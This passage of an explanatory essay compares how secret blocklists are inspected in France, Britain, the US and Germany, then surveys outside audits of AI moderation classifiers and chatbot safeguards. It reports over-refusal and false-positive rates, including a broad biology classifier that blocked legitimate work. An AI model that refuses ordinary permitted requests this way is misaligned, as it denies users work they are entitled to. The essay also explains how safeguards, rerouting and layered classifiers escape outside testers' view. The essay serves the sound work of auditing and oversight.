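A school system that won the right to inspect its filter's blocklist would still have to decide who reads it, how many entries they check, and what happens when they disagree with one. Several countries have had to settle these questions, mostly for lists of child abuse images and terrorist propaganda, which few people think should be public. In France, a judge looks at every police request. A British charity invites inspectors in for two days at a time, and an American one paid a company to check its entire list. Regulators in Germany and Britain have focused on approving the filtering product.

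### France: a judge looks at every request

A French law of November 2014 lets the police have web pages removed or blocked without a court order if the pages show child sexual abuse or incite or glorify terrorism. The police cybercrime office first asks the publisher or host to take the page down. If the page is still up after 24 hours, or if the site gives no contact details, the office can order internet providers to block it. It can also ask search engines to delist the page.

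The same law created an inspector, called the "qualified person", who receives all of these requests. A member of CNIL, the data-protection authority, held the post until 2022, when it passed to a member of Arcom, the broadcasting and internet regulator. The regulator picks the inspector from its own board and supplies the staff, so the police neither choose nor employ the person who checks them. In 2024 the qualified person was Laurence Pécaut-Rivolier, a judge at the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. Her deputy, Denis Rapone, came from the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court.

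Pécaut-Rivolier and Rapone write in *Rapport d'activité de la personnalité qualifiée 2024* that each week one of them views the material behind the new requests on dedicated computers, which also show the police's reasons. Staff volunteers operate the computers after a psychological assessment. If the qualified person thinks a request is unlawful, she can recommend that the police withdraw it and, if they refuse, take them to an administrative court.

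| Year | Removal requests checked | Blocking requests checked | Delisting requests checked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2015 | 589 | 283 | 511 |
| 2016 | 2,561 | 874 | 2,077 |
| 2017 | 35,110 | 763 | 3,115 |
| 2018 | 18,014 | 879 | 6,581 |
| 2019 | 11,757 | 420 | 5,883 |
| 2020 | 50,448 | 519 | 4,138 |
| 2021 | 133,295 | 439 | 4,209 |
| 2022 | 82,754 | 393 | 2,951 |
| 2023 | 118,160 | 681 | 7 |
| 2024 | 87,054 | 536 | 23 |

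The qualified person made no objections in 2024, which could mean that the police made no mistakes or that the inspection missed them. The two inspectors reviewed nearly 88,000 requests in 40 sessions of one to two hours, an average of little more than three seconds per request even if every session lasted two hours. Many of the requests concern copies of videos they have already seen, and they have asked for software that would recognize these. Three seconds may be enough for a familiar video, but it is too short to read a political pamphlet, so the inspectors can only study a doubtful case properly if they go through the others very fast.

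The police now also discuss doubtful material with the qualified person before they send a request. This probably helps publishers, since it can stop a bad request before anyone acts on it. But the published figures don't include objections made at that stage, so a reader can't tell how often the qualified person changed the outcome.

### The posts that reached a court

The best evidence that the French inspector is independent comes from a dispute over Indymedia, a network of activist news sites. In autumn 2017, four posts on its Nantes and Grenoble sites claimed responsibility for setting fire to vehicles belonging to the police, the gendarmerie or their officers. The cybercrime office asked for all four to be removed for inciting or glorifying terrorism, and asked search engines to delist two of them. Alexandre Linden, the qualified person at CNIL, recommended that the police withdraw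 the requests. The interior ministry refused in February 2018, and he sued within a week. *On peut rire de tout, même du terrorisme* (Dufour, 2019) covered Linden's work for the legal press.

The Tribunal administratif de Cergy-Pontoise (2019), an administrative court near Paris, agreed with Linden. It accepted that the posts praised the fires and encouraged readers to start more. But French law treats arson as terrorism only if it is connected with an effort to seriously disturb public order through intimidation or terror. The court found no evidence that the arsonists had coordinated their attacks or belonged to a terrorist organization, or that the fires had affected a substantial part of the population. Because the fires were not terrorism, praising them could not be glorification of terrorism, and the police had in effect put the posts in the wrong category. The police had also given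 Linden no evidence for their classification, although a decree required them to.

The court annulled the requests more than 16 months after the police had sent the first one. It refused to order the police to tell Indymedia, the internet providers or the search engines about the annulment. A search engine that had delisted a post might therefore never have learned that the request was void.

A similar dispute began in October 2023, when the police asked for pictures to be removed from an online shop. The shop sold T-shirts, caps and mugs with the name of Action Directe, a defunct armed group, without commenting on the group. The qualified person considered the request a disproportionate restriction on free expression and recommended withdrawing it. The ministry didn't comply, and she went to court in February 2024. The case was still pending when the 2024 report came out in 2025.

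Part of the delay came from the procedure. If the ministry did not answer a recommendation, the qualified person had to wait two months before she could sue, and the police request stayed in force in the meantime. A law that parliament adopted in April 2025 lets her go straight to court over terrorist content. She has 48 hours to file, and the court then has 72 hours to rule. This should help a lot, but 48 hours is very little time for an inspector who views most requests once a week. Pécaut-Rivolier and Rapone warn that the deadline, which also runs over weekends, could be very hard to meet.

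### Britain: a hotline that invites its inspectors

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which keeps Britain's list of child abuse pages, has no statutory basis. The internet industry set it up in 1996 under government pressure, and it became an independent charity in 2005. Its analysts decide whether reported images are criminal. If a page with criminal images is hosted abroad, they add its address to a blocklist that internet providers and filtering companies use under license. The analysts assessed 451,210 reports in 2025 and confirmed 311,610 of them, according to the *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*.

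In December 2008 the IWF listed Wikipedia's article on *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions whose original cover showed a naked girl. The block stopped people from reading the text as well. OpenNet Initiative's *UK Blocks Access to Wikipedia Entry on Controversial Scorpions Album* pointed out that the picture had its own address, so providers could have blocked it and left the article alone. The block also had an apparently unintended side effect. Providers sent their customers' traffic through proxy servers, so many British users appeared to Wikipedia to come from the same few addresses. The Register (2008) reported that Wikipedia's administrators could no longer single out vandals, so they barred most people in Britain from editing without a registered account.

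The IWF reconsidered the listing under its appeals procedure. A spokeswoman said that, to her knowledge, the organization had never before reassessed anything it had listed, according to a Guardian report quoted in National Review (2008). It was then adding more than 10,000 images and pages a year. The reassessment upheld the analysts' view that the image was potentially illegal. But the IWF's board took the page off the list because the image was so old and widely available, according to IT Pro's *IWF does u-turn on Wikipedia 'porn' blacklist* (2008).

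The legal news service Out-Law argued in an editorial, *Why the IWF was wrong to lift its ban*, that the board had given in to pressure. Popularity doesn't make an image legal, but the board had a reasonable case, since blocking one copy of a picture that is on sale everywhere protects nobody, and this block also cut readers off from an encyclopedia article. The episode is not very encouraging about the appeals procedure, which confirmed the block. The board reversed it only after a public outcry that the owner of an obscure site could not have produced.

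A few years later the board asked Ken Macdonald, a former head of the prosecution service for England and Wales, to check whether the IWF respected human rights. In *A Human Rights Audit of the Internet Watch Foundation*, which the IWF published in January 2014, Macdonald found its policies broadly compatible with privacy and free expression. He also rejected complaints about the list's secrecy as unreasonable. But he thought the appeals procedure was too weak for a private body carrying out a form of censorship. Under that procedure, an IWF manager would look at the content again, and if the appellant persisted, the police would make the final decision. Macdonald wanted a retired judge to make that decision instead. He also wanted the judge to lead an inspection at least every two years, with a human rights expert on the team, and the findings to be published.

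He also examined how the analysts handled doubtful cases. If they couldn't tell whether a person was under 18, they acted only on clear evidence of age from the police or a children's charity. For the least serious category of image, they applied a stricter test than the police did and needed a senior colleague to agree. Macdonald acknowledged that this would leave some illegal images online, but thought it an acceptable trade-off for letting an industry body do the work. His terms of reference covered the IWF's structure, policies and practices, and he produced no error rate for the list.

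The IWF adopted at least some of Macdonald's proposals. A retired High Court judge, Mark Hedley, now leads the inspections, and the IWF promises one every two years in *Audits and inspections*. The inspection described in *Internet Watch Foundation Inspection Report 2022* (2022) took two days. Hedley brought a computer security specialist, a clinical psychologist and a police expert on image databases. The report does not describe any of them as an expert on human rights or free expression, the perspective Macdonald had most wanted to add.

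The board asked the team to check active entries and sample older decisions for consistency. The inspectors concluded that the work was excellent, but they didn't publish how many entries they checked or how many they disagreed with. The report's most informative number comes from the IWF's own quality controllers, who review nearly every decision and intervene in 8–10% of them, mostly over technical errors. This is good evidence of careful work inside the organization, but it isn't an outside measurement of the list, which the inspectors couldn't have made by hand in two days.

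Hedley's team also noted that the procedure for appealing against orders to British hosts to remove material had "never been invoked". (The Wikipedia dispute concerned the blocklist.) One inspector read all the complaints about the hotline's decisions and agreed with the IWF that none should be upheld. Even so, a lack of appeals is weak evidence of accuracy. The Open Rights Group's *Informal Censorship* says that companies using the list have often blocked pages without explanation, and a reader who sees only a broken page has no reason to appeal. Someone whose legal picture was on the list might also hesitate to argue about it in public.

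The inspectors can only advise. In 2019 they suggested that the board minute its discussion of their report and the previous one, but they had not asked to see the minutes (IWF, 2019), so they hadn't checked whether the board had discussed their earlier advice. A site owner can probably go to court, however. Macdonald concluded that judges would treat the IWF's decisions as public acts open to judicial review, and the board promised him it would never argue otherwise.

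### The United States: every entry, twice

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) keeps a list of hashes, short codes that work like fingerprints of images and videos. Technology companies that choose to use the list compute the hash of each file on their platforms and check it against the list to find copies of known abuse material without holding the originals. An auditor can't judge an image from its hash and has to see the picture itself, which is illegal for almost everyone to possess.

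Although no law required an audit, in 2023 NCMEC hired Concentrix, a company that moderates content for large businesses, to check the whole list. NCMEC chose Concentrix through a competitive process, trained the company's nine moderators to use the review system and had them work at an NCMEC office in Rochester, New York. According to the company's report (Concentrix, 2024), NCMEC gave no direction once the audit had begun. Two moderators independently decided whether each of the 538,922 items on the list met the federal definition of child pornography.

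The moderators found 59 exceptions, about one entry in 9,000. Fifty-five items did not meet the definition, including five cartoons. Two videos were damaged, and in two cases the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult. NCMEC told Concentrix that it had removed all 59 within five business days.

This is the most thorough audit of a secret list covered here. NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images* calls the results "impressive", and they are, but the method had some weaknesses. The moderators spent 40–65% of their working week on the review for eight weeks. If they worked eight-hour days, they had roughly four to six seconds per item, and 60% of the items were videos. They also knew that NCMEC had already classified everything they saw as illegal, which might have made them more likely to agree. Concentrix did not report how often its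 two reviewers disagreed with each other, which would have helped to show how carefully they looked.

Even if the moderators missed nine out of ten errors, only about one entry in 900 would be wrong. Bennett Haselton reported that about three in four of the student pages he checked on I-Gear's list were wrongly listed.

A random sample would have taken much less work and given a good estimate of the error rate. But errors were so rare that a sample of 3,000 items would most likely have contained none, and the 59 exceptions would have stayed on the list. Full review is worth the effort when each wrong entry can do serious harm. Here, a match may lead a company to report a customer for possessing child abuse images.

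Concentrix audited the list but did not examine how companies computed or compared the hashes. In use, one wrong hash can produce many false matches if it belongs to a popular picture. Concentrix also did not check what was missing from the list.

### Approving the product

Germany's youth-protection programs are filters that parents install at home. To qualify under an agreement between the federal states, a program must distinguish between age groups, recognize unsuitable content as well as current technology allows, and be easy to use. An industry self-regulation body, such as the FSM, decides whether a program qualifies, and state media authorities supervise its decisions. The decision also matters to websites, which can meet their duty to protect minors by giving their pages an age label that an approved program can read.

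In 2019 the regulators tried to overturn the FSM's approval of JusProg, the best-known of these programs, arguing that it did not work on many of the devices children used, phones in particular. The media authority for Berlin and Brandenburg declared the approval invalid, but a Berlin court suspended that decision a few months later. The regulators had a good point about phones, but the dispute was about which devices the filter covered, not whether it blocked the right pages. A program can therefore gain or lose official approval for reasons that have little to do with its blocklist.

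Britain is preparing a stricter scheme for software that detects terrorist content or child abuse. Under the Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can order a social media or search service to use accredited technology. For child abuse content, it can instead order the service to make its best efforts to develop or find technology that meets minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom advises on those standards and the government sets them. After a consultation that began with Ofcom's *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024), it sent its advice in May 2026. (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.)

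MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom recommended accreditation based on an audit and rejected mandatory independent testing. An annex to the consultation suggests how difficult such testing would be. Ofcom explained that a tester would need a collection of both illegal and harmless material and would have to keep it up to date. The tester would also have to reduce the risk that a developer had already used the same files to build its product, a problem much like the one Haselton had with N2H2.

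These difficulties are real, but dropping the requirement leaves auditors relying on the developer's own figures. They can check from the developer's documents that it tested its product sensibly, but a developer has every reason to choose test material on which its product does well. An independent test on even a small hidden collection would have been a useful check. Such checks matter more as regulators ask for more detection. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026), published in November, announced stronger rules for sites and apps.

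### Where inspection worked

| | Who picks the inspector | What the inspector checks | Published result | What can follow an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | The regulator, from its own board | Every request | No objections in 2024 | A recommendation, then a court order |
| IWF | The IWF's board | Procedures and some entries | Praise, but no error rate | Advice to the board |
| NCMEC | NCMEC, after a competition | Every entry, twice | 59 exceptions among 538,922 | Voluntary removal |
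| Germany | The self-regulation body assesses the program | The program against legal criteria | Approval of JusProg, which regulators contested | Loss of approval |
| Ofcom's proposal | Ofcom or a body it appoints | The technology, by audit | None as of May 2026 | No accreditation |

Only the French inspector has a legal way to overturn a decision that the list's keeper wants to keep, and she usually needs a court to do it. She can annul a removal order herself if another EU country sent it to a French host, but she received no such orders in 2024. Concentrix could not have forced NCMEC to remove anything, but it didn't need to, because NCMEC wanted a clean list and lost nothing by making 59 deletions. The French police had decided that the Indymedia posts were terrorist propaganda and were prepared to defend that view in court, so an inspector without legal powers would have failed to overturn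 their decision.

The NCMEC audit gives the best measurement, and the French system best handles a list keeper who disagrees with the inspector. The French system would be better still if the qualified person published the number of requests that the police dropped or changed after talking to her. The IWF inspections are useful to an organization that already wants to do well, and they help protect the welfare of staff who do a very unpleasant job. Outsiders learn little from them about whether any particular entry is correct.

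### Why some lists are easier to check

An inspector can usually recognize a child abuse image on sight. The law defines the category, almost everyone agrees with the law, and the image contains most of the evidence. Two reviewers working separately will mostly reach the same answer in seconds, so a company can check half a million items in eight weeks.

Some cases are hard to judge here too. Hedley's team wrote that a 14-year-old can easily look 18, and the French inspectors sometimes have to judge drawings or use information about where an image came from. But a list's keeper can leave such cases off, as the IWF did when its analysts weren't sure of someone's age. Such a list will do very well in an audit that looks only for wrong entries, but it will also underblock, which none of these inspections measured.

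Adult pornography is much harder to judge. The IWF's analysts had to decide whether it would "deprave or corrupt" its viewers, a test in Britain's obscenity law that Macdonald said had troubled police and prosecutors for years. Public attitudes had changed, juries had become reluctant to convict, and the IWF had no lawyers on its staff. In 2012 it examined 3,320 adult images and took action on none. Macdonald advised it to drop the category, and by 2019 it had done so.

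About a fifth of the removal requests that the French inspectors checked between 2015 and 2024 concerned terrorist content, but the Indymedia and Action Directe disputes both involved requests of this kind. A reviewer can't tell from a slogan on a mug whether the seller admires a terrorist group, is making a joke or only wants to make money. France has since extended the system to images of torture, for a trial period, and to online drug sales. Pécaut-Rivolier and Rapone point out that the criminal code does not define torture, and that a reviewer who has only a video, without context or an investigation, may find it hard to apply the courts' definition.

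The "adult" and "extremist" categories of a commercial filter are even harder to check, because no statute defines them. An inspector could compare entries with the maker's written definition, but if that definition were vague, honest reviewers would disagree about many of them. If Concentrix's moderators had disputed even 5% of NCMEC's list, someone would have had to rule on about 27,000 entries. Even with a legal definition, the court in Cergy-Pontoise needed a hearing and a long judgment to decide whether four posts were terrorist propaganda.

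## What can outsiders learn about an AI safety classifier by querying it?

Researchers can test an AI classifier much as they test a web filter, by sending it material and recording what it blocks. Their largest tests have covered moderation services, the classifiers that companies such as Google, Amazon and OpenAI offer to websites for screening users' comments. Many of these services return a score for each message, so a tester learns more from each query than from a chatbot's refusal. Chatbot safeguards are harder to test, and a tester can easily test the wrong one.

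### One classifier, four test sets

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five moderation services between March and August 2024. They used four collections of messages that other researchers had labeled as hateful or harmless. Civil Comments has long comments written by people, and HateXplain has short, blunt ones. SBIC and ToxiGen contain more implied hate, and ToxiGen is partly machine-written. The table gives each service's false positive rate on the harmless messages.

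| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | SBIC | HateXplain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 7.5% | 12.9% | 44.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 76.8% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 16.4% | 20.4% | 32.0% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 17.1% | 9.0% | 41.1% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw, owned by Google's parent) | 1.2% | 3.3% | 21.8% | 42.3% |

Google's service did worst on every set of messages. Results for the other services often depended more on the set than on the company. For example, Perspective's rate on HateXplain was 35 times its rate on ToxiGen. Its low rate on ToxiGen is less impressive than it looks, because it also missed 75% of the hateful messages there.

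Jigsaw reported an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random hateful message a higher score than a random harmless one. Hartmann and colleagues got 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw had released, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets. Jigsaw's figures seem to have been accurate for the kind of message it tested, but Perspective could perform much worse on a website with a different kind of commenter.

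Some of the apparent errors were probably correct decisions. Two of the researchers read a sample of the supposedly harmless messages that the services had flagged. They judged 13% of Perspective's and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful, and were unsure about roughly as many more. This wouldn't account for Google's figures, but it makes small differences between the better services hard to interpret.

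### Which words set a classifier off

A tester can avoid arguments about labels by changing one word in a sentence and comparing the scores. Hartmann and colleagues did this with 34 terms for minority groups, replacing each with a term for the corresponding majority. On a scale from zero to one, sentences scored 0.24 higher on average with "gay" than with its majority counterpart. Nothing else in the sentence changed, so the word must have caused the difference. To find other words that caused misclassifications, the researchers masked parts of each misclassified message and queried the service again. At Perspective's limit of one query per second, this step took two weeks of continuous requests.

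In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem in longer, more creative writing. They ran about 568,000 texts, including plot summaries of films and television episodes, through five systems. They didn't need to pay people to label the summaries, because they treated a summary as text that should pass if the film or episode was rated suitable for 13-year-olds. This standard is sensible because AI companies generally require users to be at least 13.

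Proebsting and colleagues then divided each group's false positive rate by the overall rate. On the creative material, OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 3% of all texts but five times that share of texts about men. The classifier may have been responding to violence rather than to the word "man", since violence was the most common theme among the wrongly flagged summaries and films about men may contain more of it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations with this material. With short template phrases in which only the group's name changed, OpenAI's service flagged almost nothing for most groups but flagged gay and transgender terms at 3.6 times the overall rate. OpenAI had trained the classifier on similar templates, so its low rates for the other groups may not hold for ordinary writing.

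One of Proebsting and colleagues' findings about Google is weaker because they used each text's highest score in any category, and Google's service scores text for topics such as health, finance and "Religion & Belief" as well as for harm. A text about Islam that scores high for religion is correctly labeled. It is blocked only if a website chooses to block religion, much as the Rockwood school district chose to block its filter's "human sexuality" category.

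The choice of fairness measure can reverse the ranking of classifiers. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) compared four closed classifiers and found Google's the fairest and OpenAI's the least fair, particularly for sexual orientation. But OpenAI's was the least biased in the word-swapping test by Hartmann and colleagues. Achara and Chhabra relied largely on demographic parity, which compares how often a classifier flags comments about different groups, whether or not the comments deserve it. A classifier that flagged every comment would score as perfectly fair by that measure. Google's service did flag a larger share of comments than the others, so its good score is weak evidence that it is fair.

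Achara and Chhabra counted any score above 0.5 as a flag. When they raised the threshold to 0.7, some fairness results improved and others got worse. They also checked whether a classifier gave the same verdict to two wordings of one comment. The verdict usually stayed the same when they translated a comment into German and back, but it did so much less often when a language model paraphrased the comment. An auditor who tests each text in only one wording may therefore report a mistake that disappears when the text is reworded slightly.

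### A hidden layer on Twitch

Websites build the moderation services into their own systems. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested a finished product, the AutoMod tool that screens live chat on the streaming site Twitch. They opened channels that nobody else could see and used three bots. One posted messages, another recorded which messages reached the chat, and the third collected Twitch's notices of what AutoMod had held back and why.

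With all the discrimination filters at their strictest, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages and blocked about 16% of the harmless ones. The researchers also had a language model write harmless sentences built around 20 sensitive phrases, for instance to teach about a term or to encourage the people it describes. AutoMod blocked 98.5% of these at the strictest setting and 89.5% at a milder one. Twitch's guidelines allow such uses when the intent is clear, so AutoMod should have let these sentences through under the company's own rules. But the sentences were deliberately difficult cases, so 89.5% is a poor estimate of how often AutoMod blocks harmless messages in ordinary chat, just as *Consumer Reports*' 63% was a poor estimate for the ordinary web.

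Some messages never reached the chat, and AutoMod never reported holding them. This happened to 55% of the hateful test messages about sex, sexuality and gender. Most of the missing messages contained slurs, and Shukla and colleagues suspect that an undocumented filter removes them before they reach AutoMod. The finding is a good counterexample to Seth Finkelstein's view that outsiders could find a hidden category only by reading the list. The researchers noticed the missing messages because Twitch let them see both the chat and AutoMod's decisions. A chatbot company could offer testers a similar log, but users normally see only the final reply.

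Twitch repeatedly banned the bots, even though they stayed within its limits on posting speed, and the team had to create 30 developer accounts to finish the work.

### When the chatbot itself refuses

A chatbot may decline a question because a separate classifier blocked it or because its developer trained the model to refuse, and outsiders may not be able to tell which. In the February 2026 conference paper *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues measured the combined effect of classifiers and training. They translated 1,118 sensitive statements into 13 languages and collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models, querying the online models through connections in 12 countries.

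They counted both outright refusals and what they call soft moderation, such as evasive replies and heavy disclaimers. Soft moderation affected 14.3% of replies in German and 24.9% in Zulu. Across all languages and topics, Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest combined rate, 38%, and GPT-4.1 the lowest, 21%.

Soft moderation is hard to measure. Google's Gemini classified 16% of the replies as soft moderation, OpenAI's model 17%, and the researchers' own classifier 54%. The researchers preferred their own, and two people who checked over 12,000 of its decisions agreed with 91% of them. But one of the researchers' examples of correct detection is a reply expressing strong disagreement with the statement that gay people are a burden to society and explaining why. Many people would not call such an argument moderation. Outright refusals are a firmer measure, because the three models' results for them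 differed by less than three percentage points on average.

Queries from Russia met the most moderation, but only three of the eight online models were available there, and one of them was Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the mix of models could account for some of the difference between countries. A comparison within one model is more convincing. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated its replies to German political statements about 74% more often for queries from India than for queries from Brazil. However, the team generally asked each question only once, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on a second try.

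### Testing the wrong system

Most of these audits used developer interfaces, which let a program send queries and collect the answers. Ordinary people use websites and apps, where a company may add other instructions and safeguards. Testing a website is slow. In *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026), the ChatGPT and Gemini websites blocked automated queries, so the researchers pasted in each question by hand.

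They gave 100 sensitive statements to both chatbots through both routes in October 2025 and concluded that the websites were consistently stricter. Their evidence for this is mixed:

| Who judged the pairs of replies | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: developer interface stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: developer interface stricter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
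| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

The human judges found a difference of only two statements in a hundred for each chatbot, which chance could easily produce. Claude Haiku's judgments showed a very large difference for ChatGPT, but they matched the human judges' on just 14% of those pairs. The team's own classifier, which scored each reply separately, scored Gemini's developer interface as stricter than its website, 89% to 78%. ChatGPT's replies were about twice as long on the website, while Gemini's were about a third longer through the developer interface. The website and the developer interface clearly don't give the same product, but this study doesn't establish that one has a stricter filter.

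A company can contest an audit by saying that some of its safeguards may have been inactive during the test. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on questions about voting. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about a third of the time. According to McQue's report for the broadcaster NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test had used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results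 on the website.

Anthropic's objection was reasonable in principle, and the nonprofit gave the right kind of answer. The problem was also well known. In an earlier election test, described in the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers*, about 50 experts questioned five models through developer interfaces, and the organizers warned that responses on the websites might differ. A company that knows which safeguards run on which interface could publish a list, so that testers would know before they began.

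The same classifier decision on Claude Fable 5 had different effects depending on how a tester accessed the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's own apps passed a flagged prompt to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered it. Through the developer interface, the same flag produced a refusal unless the tester had turned on a fallback. Claude Code, a programming tool, recorded the change of model in a separate log, not in the answer. A tester who counted refusals there would have found too few, and one who graded the answers would have attributed some of Opus's answers to Fable.

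A label can also make it unclear which system was tested. One of the five systems in the study by Proebsting and colleagues appears as "Anthropic", but it was the general-purpose Claude model with a prompt asking it to moderate text. It wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless material in the traditional datasets, mostly online comments. This figure is not evidence about the separate classifiers that guard Claude.

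### What the companies report

A company can measure its classifier on real traffic, which outsiders can't do. Sharma and colleagues, who developed Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, tested them on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from free and paying users of Claude's website and found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. That is 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.6 points. Cunningham and colleagues later said that this increase and the 23% more computing the system needed limited its practical use. Their replacement system refused 0.05% of traffic.

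The traffic figures do put an upper limit on wrong refusals. Nearly all requests are harmless, so even if every refusal had been a mistake, the newer system's false positive rate across all users would have been only about 0.05%. That is a very good result for the average user, but a small group could fare far worse, as with David Burt's averages for school filters. If one request in 2,000 concerned virology and the classifier refused all of those and nothing else, the overall rate would still be 0.05%.

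Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* objected that this average means little to people whose work consists of the sort of queries that trigger them. In its August 2026 account of the biology safeguards, Anthropic acknowledged that it had launched with a very broad classifier, and said the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the safeguards. Launching sooner may have been the better choice for most customers, but the broad classifier made the model less useful to biologists, and the 5% figure doesn't show how much less.

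Outsiders could help fill this gap by putting ordinary biology exam questions to Fable and to an older model without the same classifier, then counting the questions that only Fable blocked. Security researchers could do the same with routine defensive tasks. Companies could also make the comparison themselves and publish refusal rates by profession or subject, which would be more informative than another average across all users.

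### Classifiers that anyone can run

Some developers publish their classifiers' weights. In 2022 Javier Rando and colleagues examined an undocumented filter that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion and ran on users' own machines. They found that it targeted sexual images but ignored violence. Meta's Llama Guard, which checks conversations with chatbots, is also available to download, and its prompt lists the categories it should flag. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever written policy the deployer gives it, so an auditor can change a rule and see how the verdicts change.

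A classifier with published weights can still be inaccurate. Llama Guard wrongly flagged about 20% of the traditional material tested by Proebsting and colleagues and 6% of the creative material. They read 50 of its errors on the creative texts and found no politics, religion, identity bias, sex, hate or violence in 34 of them. They used a hosted copy, but anyone with the weights could rerun the same 50 texts on a fixed version and look inside the model for the cause of the errors.

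An auditor with a local copy can also keep the test questions private. Anthropic requires all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. A company with such records could correct the errors on an auditor's questions without correcting similar errors elsewhere, as N2H2 did with the first 1,000 domains in Bennett Haselton's test. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, but an outsider would have trouble ruling it out.

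A local copy of a model may not behave like the public service. Lipphardt and colleagues tested the Chinese model DeepSeek on their own machines and through the company's interface, and found soft moderation about 15% more common, in relative terms, on their own machines. An audit of published weights applies to a deployed product only if the company uses the same weights, instructions and settings.

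### What queries leave hidden

When a classifier blocks a harmless question about viruses, a tester who hasn't seen its policy can't tell whether the classifier misapplied the policy, which would be an overblock, or correctly applied a very broad one. The tester therefore doesn't know whether to complain about the classifier or the policy. Hartmann and colleagues found that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI did not provide detailed descriptions of what their services counted as hate speech, so the researchers had to match each company's categories to the test labels as best they could.

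Outsiders can study a classifier's threshold only when the service returns scores. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's classifier usually ranked hateful messages above harmless ones (its AUC was 0.87), but it sorted only 70% of messages correctly. This suggests that a different threshold would have helped, which nobody could have learned from refusals alone. Chains of classifiers hide more from outsiders, because the first check can be allowed to raise many false alarms, as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains. A user whose harmless question is flagged by the first check but cleared by the second gets a normal answer and can't tell that the question was flagged.

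Rerouting is even harder to detect if the company doesn't announce it. A weaker answer could come from a substitute model or from the requested model, whose answers vary in quality. A tester could compare many answers with those of known models, but would need to suspect a switch first, and if the switch affected only a few subjects, most comparisons wouldn't reveal it.

Companies also change classifiers without telling outsiders what they changed. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their first two experiments after about three months and got consistent results. But several of the services did not disclose their model's version, so if the results had shifted, the researchers could not have told whether the company had retrained the classifier or moved a threshold.

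Outsiders have the most trouble learning how often a block is wrong in real use, because that depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. Half of the messages in Civil Comments were hateful, so only about 8% of Amazon's flags there were wrong. On a website where one comment in a hundred is hateful, the same error rates would make about 89% of the flags wrong. To estimate this share for a particular website, an auditor would need a sample of its traffic.

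## Do AI companies have better reasons for secrecy than filter makers had?

An auditor who wants a sample of a classifier's traffic or a copy of its policy has to ask the company that runs it, and the company may well refuse. Filter makers gave their reasons for refusing in 2003, when they urged the Copyright Office to end its exemption for people who decrypted blocklists. AI companies can use most of the same arguments, and a few that filter makers lacked.

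### What the filter makers argued

Burt, writing for N2H2 and two other makers, gave three reasons for not publishing a complete blocklist. The first was that the lists were proprietary, like the legal database LexisNexis, which customers may search but not copy wholesale. The comparison is fair on copying, but LexisNexis customers can read what their searches return, while a filter's customers mostly learn of an entry when a page fails to open.

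The second reason for secrecy was the cost of building a list. Websense estimated that it had spent 40 person-years sorting its four million entries, and Burt put the total cost of a good list at tens of millions of dollars. He warned that a "parasite company" could take a published list and sell its own filter without paying to build one. His total may be too high, since 40 person-years is little more than a minute per entry and would cost perhaps two or three million dollars in wages. Even so, the list was most of the product, and a competitor with a copy could have blocked the same sites the next day.

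Burt's third reason was that children would use the list as a directory. In June 2000 Burger King's British restaurants withdrew a free CD after giving away more than a million copies with children's meals. The disc contained Net Nanny, a filter whose maker did publish its list, and users could bring up more than 2,000 pornographic addresses with a couple of mouse clicks. SurfControl's list had over 600,000.

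This was a real embarrassment, but it doesn't show that a secret list kept much pornography out of children's reach. In *Response to Written Questions of June 5, 2003*, Burt (2003) himself named three filters with open lists to show that libraries could comply with federal law without buying a secret one. One of them, squidGuard, made more than 100,000 pornographic addresses available to anyone, about as many entries as Cyber Patrol's entire list had in 2000. Burt thought the open products were much less effective because the leading commercial lists had millions of entries.

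The makers also warned about evasion and used the Cyber Patrol case as evidence. Jansson and Skala's program could reveal the blocklist, but it let children through by turning the filter off. A pupil who learns that an address is on the list still can't open it.

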